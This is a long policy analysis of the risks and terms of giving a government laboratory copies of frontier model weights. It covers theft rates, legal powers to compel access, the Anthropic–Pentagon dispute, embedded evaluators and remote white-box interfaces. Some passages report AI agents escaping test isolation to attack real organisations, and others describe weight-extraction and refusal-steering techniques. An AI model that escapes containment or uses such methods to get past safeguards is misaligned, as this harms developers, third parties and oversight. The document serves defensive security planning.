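
In 2023 the security company Wiz discovered that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The researchers had shared a link to open training material and set its permissions too broadly. A laboratory isolated from the internet could not leak data this way, but the case shows how easily one wrong setting can expose terabytes of data.

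The two model leaks that RAND counted apparently began with copies outside the developers' systems. Meta had given its 2023 model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online within about a week. Mistral blamed its 2024 leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Neither company had protected these copies like the weights of a closed frontier model, so the cases are weak evidence of how well a guarded laboratory would protect its weights. But they show that a developer can lose a model through someone it trusted with a copy.

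### Why these cases give no reliable rate

Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira became famous because the public saw what they took. Someone who stole a model for a foreign state would try to keep the theft secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for money, and Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst whom Cuba recruited because of her political views. Both spied for more than a decade before investigators caught them.

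Companies and governments also disclose different failures. Congress and inspectors general publish some findings about agencies, and criminal trials reveal others, but an agency can classify the details of its failures. A company can often keep a theft of its own designs private, as OpenAI did for more than a year. One side may therefore have more known breaches only because more of its breaches became public.

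There is no good way to adjust the count of known leaks for the number of people and systems at risk. Roughly four million Americans are eligible for access to classified information, but most will never work near an AI model, and only a few companies hold frontier weights. Dividing known leaks by the number of clearance holders would not give the risk at a laboratory with 30 researchers, because that risk depends on what each person can copy.

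Even a perfect security record would leave a lot of uncertainty about the risk of theft. Suppose five developers had each guarded a frontier model for three years without a theft, and that any theft would have become known. If each developer's yearly risk were r, the chance of this record would be (1 − r)^15, which is about 5% when r is 18%. Fifteen years of combined experience therefore could not rule out a yearly risk of almost one in five, and one year without a theft at a government laboratory would be much weaker evidence of low risk.

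The cases are more useful for choosing controls. A developer could ask a laboratory to show that nobody working alone can copy data to a portable drive, that administrators cannot read the weights, and that someone would notice an unusual transfer within hours.

### What a second copy adds

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of theft is 5% at the developer and 2% at the government site. If the two risks are independent, the chance of no theft at either site in a given year is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so the chance of at least one theft is 6.9%.

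Over three years the risk is 1 − 0.931³, or 19.3%, compared with 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, for the developer's copy alone. The government site adds five percentage points, even though its yearly risk is less than half the developer's. If the government deleted its copy after one year, the three-year total would be 16.0%. Early deletion is one of the simplest ways to limit the extra risk, because most research does not need the copy after the project ends.

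The next table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Arrangement | Risk in one year | Risk over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's copy only | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Government copy added, with independent risks | 6.9% | 19.3% |
| As above, but half the thefts at the government site happen in the same year as a theft at the developer | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| Government site as risky as the developer | 9.8% | 26.5% |
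| Second site raises the developer's own risk to 6% | 7.9% | 21.8% |
| Government help lowers the developer's own risk to 3.06%, with a second copy | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| The same help without a second copy | 3.1% | 8.9% |

The two risks are probably not fully independent, because both sites might use the same chips, software and suppliers, and a state that badly wanted the model might attack both. If thefts tend to happen together, the second site adds less to the chance of losing the weights at least once. The combined yearly risk must lie between 5%, if every theft at the government site coincides with one at the developer, and 7%, if the two never coincide. Assuming independence therefore makes little difference compared with the uncertainty about the 5% and the 2%.

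How much a government site adds to the risk of theft also depends on the attacker. An intelligence service that could carry out only one operation would probably attack whichever site it thought weaker. If that were the developer's, the government site might add little to the risk from that service. Most insiders, however, can steal only where they work, so a dishonest administrator at the government site would add to the risk however weak the developer's security was.

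A second site could also make the developer less secure. The developer's engineers would travel to the laboratory, and government staff would learn how the company protects its models. An intruder in one organisation might use connections between the two to get into the other. If these changes raised the developer's yearly risk from 5% to 6%, the combined yearly risk would be 7.9%, as in the table.

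The government could argue that its help would make the developer safer by improving staff vetting, sharing warnings about foreign spies and carrying out realistic attacks to find weaknesses. To offset the risk of the second copy, this help would have to cut the developer's own yearly risk by nearly two-fifths, from 5% to about 3.06%. That might be possible at a company with poor security but would be harder at one with strong security.

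But the government could give the same help without receiving the weights. The developer's risk would then be about 3.1% a year, and a second copy would raise it back to 5%. The help is a reason to make the copy only if the developer could not get it otherwise, for example because the law allowed it only for companies with a classified contract.

### What can leak without the file

People can leak a developer's methods without copying a single weight. In a July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 44 ways to steal what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Twenty specialists contributed to the study. Six of the 44 methods were new additions to RAND's earlier work on weights:

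- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out in apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

The specialists worried most about employees, who might reveal something valuable at a conference or over dinner without realising it was sensitive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, in which hired testers obtained sensitive information by sight in 91% of their attempts. Almost half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A secure room with no windows and strict entry rules would prevent much of this, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from revealing something elsewhere.

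Some specialists with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding such rooms was necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence work considered it essential against foreign states. A government laboratory would already have some of these protections, so it would spend less than a company that had to build them.

How much government researchers could learn depends on their access. They could use complete activation records to learn how many layers the model has and how many numbers each layer produces. The weights would reveal more of the architecture and, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, some of the methods used to create or improve the model. Training records would give researchers still more to remember and possibly disclose.

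A stolen method can be more valuable than a stolen model, because a rival developer could apply the method to every model it trains afterwards. Anyone with enough computing power can use a stolen model immediately, but a developer using a stolen method also needs its own data and skilled engineers, so methods are especially attractive to a state with a strong AI industry. Some methods give an advantage for only weeks before other developers discover them, but others may remain useful for years.

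Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into compartments so that few people know a complete method. At their highest security level, nobody would work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They acknowledge this would be difficult for AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas. Dividing knowledge should be easier in a government laboratory, because a researcher who tests a probe does not need to know how the developer trained the model.

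When a project ends, the laboratory can delete the weights, but its staff will still remember what they learned. The laboratory can use confidentiality agreements and exit interviews to remind them of their duties, but a developer cannot check what they later tell a new employer. The 2% yearly risk in the calculation covers only theft of the weights, so the total risk to a developer's secrets would be higher.

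### Keeping the model inside

The laboratory must also stop a model from reaching outside systems during a test. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. That same month, OpenAI agents meant to be isolated for a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

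A government laboratory might run similar tests near classified networks, where a mistake could be even more serious, so staff should check before each test that the model has no route to any other system, including the laboratory's own office network. The physical limit on outgoing data would also slow a model that tried to send out its own weights.

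## On what terms would a developer let the weights go?

A US developer can still refuse to hand over its weights. The June 2026 executive order on early access to new models is voluntary and does not mention weights, and no US court has tested whether an older law could compel a developer to supply them. A developer that agreed would want limits on how the government used the copy, control of the keys, a deletion date and compensation if the weights leaked. Hardware can enforce some of these terms, but limits on use depend almost entirely on trust. Trust between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in 2026, and a court ruling for the Pentagon may make it legally risky for a developer to hold the keys.

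### Early access under the June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers that take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Several developers had already agreed in May to give CAISI early access, according to the accounting firm EY.

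The order does not define "access". The most natural reading is black-box access, perhaps with the safety filters off, because officials could measure a model's hacking ability by sending it tasks and reading the results, and 30 days is too short for most research on a model's internals. The framework may define access more broadly, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finalised it in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models.

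In return, the order provides for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These cover most of what a developer would worry about, but the order sets no standard for any of them. It does not specify a security level, limit who may copy a model or require deletion after 30 days. Its closing provisions prevent anyone from enforcing it against the government in court, so a developer would need a separate contract to hold an agency to these requirements.

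### How voluntary the access is

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. CNBC reported in July, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen those organisations themselves (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as ad hoc (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

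The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) gives the most detailed criticism in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. She points out that in the weeks after the order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access, but nobody had published the criteria. Developers also did not know when the 30 days began, what happened when they ended, or how to appeal.

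The White House calls participation voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. In a social media post mentioned in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House also denied conducting oversight of AI models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says the order stops short of mandatory approval but appears intended to achieve something similar through voluntary participation.

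The White House is right that the order cannot force companies to hand over their models, and De Mooy agrees. But a developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's models for 19 days may not feel free to refuse. The pressure reported so far has concerned when developers release a model and to whom. None of these accounts mentions a request for weights, so a developer could probably take part in the framework without handing them over.

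### Laws that could compel access

De Mooy's one exception is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 to make the company provide its services without restrictions. He took other action instead, so no court had to decide how far the Act reaches. The government would probably find it harder to demand model weights, which the company keeps secret and doesn't sell, than a service the company already sells.

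A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the government compel developers to hand over weights. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to supply whatever the programme needed, and the bill expressly lists model weights, code and training data. Those that refused could not deploy the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill set no security level for weights in the department's hands. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not become law when De Mooy wrote in August 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

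The European Commission can already compel access. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. For these evaluations, the Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

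Article 92 does not mention weights, but its wording is broad enough that the Commission could argue it covers them. A developer could reply that another article allows officials to request only what is strictly necessary, and that a white-box interface would be enough. That article also requires officials to protect trade secrets and keep what they receive secure. The Commission would have the strongest case for obtaining the weights themselves if a developer refused to build a white-box interface.

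Britain has no law that requires developers to give UK AISI their models, so the institute relies on agreements. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. When national security requires it, intelligence agencies and the police can get permission under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 to order somebody to decrypt data that the agencies or police lawfully hold, or in some cases to hand over the key. This power could matter if encrypted weights were already in Britain, though it would not help UK AISI directly because the institute is not an intelligence agency. A developer with staff in London therefore could not assume that holding the keys would always prevent the British state from accessing the weights.

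### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting and used its models under a policy that restricted their use. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what each side argued.

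Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. When it did not, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

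Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's written justification had relied on the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into its deployed models, but by then the government had conceded that there was none. The judge also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the ban.

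In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train in restrictions on work the Pentagon considered necessary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that this reasoning applied even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law to cover only hostile or deceptive acts. She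 warned that the majority's reading would let the government penalise any contractor for enforcing lawful terms the government disliked.

The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

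The dispute was about operations, so a civilian safety laboratory might not make the same demands, but it does show how little a developer can do once its model is running on a government network. The California court found that Anthropic's usage limits were only contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. A laboratory with its own copy of the weights would be at least as hard to supervise.

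The appeals court's ruling could also affect developer-run enclaves. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review, 2026) argues that the court's reasoning might cover any supplier that can cut off access or push software updates, though the court did not decide this. A developer that holds the keys to an enclave can cut off access by design. The law governs what agencies buy, so it might not apply to a research agreement under which the government buys nothing. But a developer that lost its defence contracts because of a research project would lose far more than it gained.

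### What else a developer could lose

A developer could lose control of its model without a theft if the government used a research copy for spying or hacking. The NSA, which decides which models the June order covers, also breaks into foreign computers. A tester who asks a model to find flaws in a program may send the same prompt as an officer who plans to exploit them. If the agency had the weights, it could also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

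Trade secrets could also leak through honest staff who later join a competing developer. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without permission, and agencies can withhold those secrets when answering freedom of information requests. These rules protect documents better than they protect design ideas.

It is also unclear who would pay for the damage from a leak. Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion by the time of the appeals court's ruling. A leak that reduced it by 1% would cost $9 billion, several times the annual budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. If thieves used the model to cause harm, the victims might also sue the developer, and no settled law determines how much of the liability the government would bear.

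Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the June order could let officials retaliate against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. He was referring to the government's role in choosing who gets early access, but having the weights would also strengthen the government in a dispute. A supplier can normally threaten to withdraw its product, but that threat would be much weaker if the government had its own working copy.

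### Terms that could answer these fears

A contract could address each of these fears, but only some of its terms would work if one side stopped cooperating.

| Term | What technology can enforce | What depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Only approved programs can run | Whether a permitted prompt serves research |
| Developer-held keys | The model cannot restart without a valid key | The host does not tamper with the hardware; the developer does not withhold keys to gain an advantage |
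| Logs open to both sides | Later changes to the log are visible | The program records everything, and somebody reads it |
| Expiry and verified deletion | Keys stop working on a set date | Nobody made a copy earlier |
| Breach liability | Very little; a hidden mark may help trace a leak | Courts assign blame, and the government can pay |
| Separation from military users | Separate machines, networks and badges | Later officials leave the arrangement in place |

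Limits on what the weights may be used for are the hardest terms to enforce. The enclave could allow only approved research programs to run, but many of these need to accept arbitrary prompts. A limit on outgoing data would not help either, because even at RAND's SL4 limit a 100-kilobyte hacking tool could leave in about a minute. The laboratory could make operational use less convenient by keeping live intelligence data off the research network and giving accounts only to named researchers, but the developer would still have to rely on someone reading the logs.

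Logs are hard to share with the developer because the prompts may be classified. The government and the developer could use a log in which each entry includes the hash, or digital fingerprint, of the one before. If anyone altered an old entry, the later fingerprints would no longer match. The developer would keep a copy of the latest fingerprint and see only basic facts, such as when each program ran and how many tokens it processed. A reviewer with a security clearance whom both sides accept would read a sample of the prompts.

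Developer-held keys provide the strongest technical control, though weaknesses in current chips limit that control. The contract could make the keys less threatening to the government by limiting when the developer may withhold them. The developer might supply keys that last 90 days and promise to refuse a new one only if the facility failed an inspection or there was evidence of copying. If a dispute arose on a random day, researchers would have on average 45 days to finish their work. The developer would have to wait about as long to be sure that the model had stopped running.

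Expiry also helps with deletion. Once the last key has expired, staff can wipe the drives, including every fine-tuned version and saved recording, while representatives of the developer and the government watch. Someone could still have copied the weights earlier. Deletion also makes it harder for other scientists to repeat an experiment, so the developer should promise to keep the same version at its own site for some years and make it available on request.

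An American agency would struggle to accept full liability. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not provided, which normally rules out an open-ended promise to cover a company's losses. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, allows such promises for unusually dangerous work connected with national defence, and Congress could authorise one specifically for a research facility. Otherwise the contract would have to cap the payment, probably far below the value of the weights, though even a capped payment would give the agency a financial reason to be careful.

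The developer would also have to prove that the leak came from the government's copy rather than its own. To make leaks traceable, it could slightly change some of the weights in each copy, using a different pattern each time that only it knew. A thief might erase the pattern by retraining or compressing the model. The government would also have to trust the developer not to plant false evidence, though an independent body could keep a record of the patterns from the start.

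A civilian agency such as NIST could keep the weights separate from military users more easily than the NSA or the Pentagon could. It could house the machines in a building that military staff cannot enter, with no connection to military networks. But a later president could end that separation by moving the programme to another department. Separation also would not protect a laboratory from disputes elsewhere in government, since Trump's instruction of February 2026 covered civilian agencies too.

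### The government's objection to a veto

Officials could object that these terms give a company too much power over research into its own product, because it could cite security to reject code, withhold keys or hold back results. Hegseth made his remark about vetoes in a dispute over military operations, but a public body investigating whether a model is dangerous has an even better reason to refuse to give the company a veto. Its findings would be of little use if people suspected the company had chosen which ones to allow.

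The objection is strong against an unlimited veto but weaker if the developer can act only to stop the weights from leaking, on grounds written down in advance. An arbiter with a security clearance could settle disagreements within days, and the model could keep running in the meantime unless there was evidence of copying. The contract could let the developer ask the laboratory to remove trade secrets from a report but not to change its conclusions, and could set a deadline after which the laboratory may publish.

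The government is not neutral either. It buys these models, wants American companies to stay ahead, and may be in dispute with the developer over other matters. De Mooy cites reports that, within days of the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If a developer gave up its veto, officials might therefore hold one over the same research, and outsiders would be less likely to notice. Giving researchers the right to publish their unclassified findings would protect them from both the developer and the government.

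An outside host could reduce the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which are independent organisations that work mainly for one agency, assess the models instead. Many of them already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on developers for money. One of these centres could also run a laboratory for weights and review logs and code. The candidates the Federation names already work for the Defense Department, which would worry a developer that wanted to keep its model away from military users. NIST sponsors a similar centre for cybersecurity, run by the non-profit MITRE, and might be a more acceptable sponsor.

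Even under a well-drafted contract, a developer could still refuse to supply its next model after an unwelcome finding. Only a law compelling access, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's, would prevent this, but it would also remove most of developers' power to insist on the security terms described here. Such a law would therefore need to set those terms itself, including the security level the laboratory must reach before it receives the weights.

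## Could researchers do the work without a government copy?

Government researchers could do most safety research without holding a frontier model's weights. They can develop methods on open-weight models, which were about four months behind the best closed models in May 2026. They could also study a closed model at the developer's offices. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators, but have not named any government body among them. A remote interface could let researchers read and alter a closed model's activations, but no developer appears to have opened one to outsiders. These substitutes work least well for white-box research with classified material and for research that must continue after a developer withdraws its model.

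### Open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the four-month lag. UK AISI put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. A government laboratory can study open-weight models freely, but it would have to guard any version it retrained to be more dangerous.

Researchers can also rely on having the same open-weight model years later. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* mentions Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was withdrawn but still circulates widely.

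Open models lag further behind developers' internal models than behind their public ones. In November 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models, the oldest of which had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If a developer keeps its best model private for three months, an open model four months behind the public frontier is about seven months behind the private one. Safety researchers would most like to examine a model while it is still private, before anyone outside the company depends on it.

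Researchers can transfer methods from an open model to a closed one more easily than they can transfer findings. A probe, for example, works only on the model it was computed from. Another model may have a different number of activations in a layer, and even if the number is the same, the activations represent different things. Researchers can reuse their labelled examples and their procedure, but they need white-box access to the closed model to compute a new probe.

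| Result on an open-weight model | What it is worth for a closed model |
|---|---|
| A procedure for training probes or bringing out hidden abilities | A good starting point, which researchers must repeat on the closed model |
| One particular probe or steering direction | Nothing directly, because the numbers fit only the original model |
| An input that makes the model fail | Worth trying through the ordinary interface |
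| A method's failure to find a simple planted fault | A good reason not to rely on the method |
| A method's rate of false alarms | A rough guess |
| Whether the model hides an objective | Almost nothing |

The last row matters most to a government. Whether one of OpenAI's models hides an objective depends on how OpenAI trained it, so finding no hidden objective in a Chinese model with similar scores is hardly evidence about OpenAI's model. Waiting for open models to catch up doesn't help, because an equally capable open model would still be a different model.

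Open models themselves also need testing. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer found no mention of safety tests in the documentation. A government laboratory could run such tests without DeepSeek's permission or a secure building.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that his company would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

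Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

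METR, a non-profit that does not accept payment for its evaluations, is a better test of the idea. In October, six of its staff received Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

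The ban on disclosing the model's architecture could seriously hinder white-box research, because complete recordings of activations reveal part of it. METR's team could still use tools that return only a score, but Anthropic might have to relax the ban for a government team that wanted to explore the model freely.

Most evaluators get less access than METR. Reuters describes three tiers of access at Anthropic, with only METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It sees less than those in the middle tier and needs approval before it publishes.

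Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the announcement). The comparison leaves out that Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its supervisor and send the examiners home.

#### What METR could publish

METR had already started a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed staff. The full report was about 100 pages long. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic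 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access after that criticism, which is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. But a government researcher would face the same redactions, and other scientists could not check a finding if the developer had removed the evidence for it.

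#### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
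- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful answers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

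Goodfire's work comes closest to the white-box research discussed here, and shows that a developer will let outsiders do it on its own premises. It is a less useful model for independent scrutiny. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

The same article argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because the projects are short, evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent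 company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Apollo's own announcement contains these terms. However, OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

#### Earlier visits and their risks

Outsiders had worked on site before September. METR and the research group Redwood each sent one person to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Both had escorts and used OpenAI computers that never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could read internal code and documents, but they could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted from their public summary. In a separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the investigators had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement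 they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Government institutes have worked closely with developers, but mostly from outside. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws and, by combining them with an attack on the AI itself, took control of an agent's session in about half its attempts. CAISI did this without the weights, though early access had helped its team understand how the system fitted together.

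An embedded team adds no second copy of the weights, but it does add insiders, and Reuters reports that developers worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. Evaluators' own offices are another weak point if they take confidential notes back there. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI's rule that devices stay on the premises would limit the risk from notes kept at evaluators' offices, but it would be less convenient.

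Researchers may be harder to find than places for them to work. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet its chief executive said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A government team would recruit from the same small group, usually at government salaries.

### Remote white-box interfaces

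With a remote white-box interface, the researcher sends an experiment to the developer's machines, specifying the model version, the text to process, a layer and an operation, such as applying a probe. A program there checks that the operation is on an approved list and that the researcher has not used up an output allowance. It then runs the experiment and returns only the result, such as a probe's score or a steered reply.

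The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service based at Northeastern University, already works much like this. Researchers write experiments using a software library called NNsight, and the service runs them on large open-weight models that would not fit on their own computers. They can read activations at any layer, change them during a run and compute gradients. The service shows that remote white-box research is practical, but it does not test whether the weights would be safe, because anyone can already download them.

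Developers of closed models have offered outsiders less. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received remote access to a version without the usual safeguards and to the model's unedited written reasoning. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 remotely over ten business days. In both cases METR worked with text, and neither summary mentions activations or gradients.

#### What an attacker could gain

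Even a narrow interface can reveal some weights. A model's last layer multiplies a list of activations, h, by a table of weights, U, to give a score for every possible next token:

z = Uh.

Suppose the example model has 16,384 activations in this layer and chooses among 100,000 tokens. Every list of 100,000 scores is then a weighted sum of the same 16,384 columns of U. Once an attacker has collected about 16,384 different lists, each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, which reveals the width of the layer. The attacker can also recover U from these lists, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

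In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They needed only an interface that revealed information about token probabilities. In the example model, U has about 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of the total, so an attacker who recovered it would still be far from having a working copy. But an interface that returned exact activations could expose much more through the composition attacks that Thiergart and colleagues describe.

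An output limit would cap this loss, as it would in an enclave. The ten million probe scores from the earlier example come to 0.004% of the size of the weights. The interface could also round the scores so that each one reveals less.

An attacker may not want an exact copy, however. Full probabilities and activations would be better than text for training an imitation. Gradients could also help an attacker find inputs that get past the public service's safeguards. Anyone who can steer a model away from refusing can use it for forbidden tasks on the developer's own machines until the developer notices and closes the account.

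Flaws in the interface could be worse than any of these. The program that handles requests runs close to the unencrypted weights, so an outsider who took control of it might be able to copy them directly instead of reconstructing them. Developers already run released models on machines that serve millions of customers, and an interface for a few dozen vetted researchers would add fairly little to that exposure. It would add more risk for an unreleased model on an isolated network, and RAND's SL5 rules would prohibit any remote connection to such a model.

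Researchers' own test systems can fail too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during hacking tests run by two outside partners. Keeping the weights at the developer does not contain a model if the researcher gives it tools on a badly isolated computer.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the US military and intelligence agencies, pay for work on better ways to connect securely to models and publish the designs for any developer to use. A shared design would let a government laboratory run the same experiment on several companies' models, which is difficult if every developer builds its own tools.

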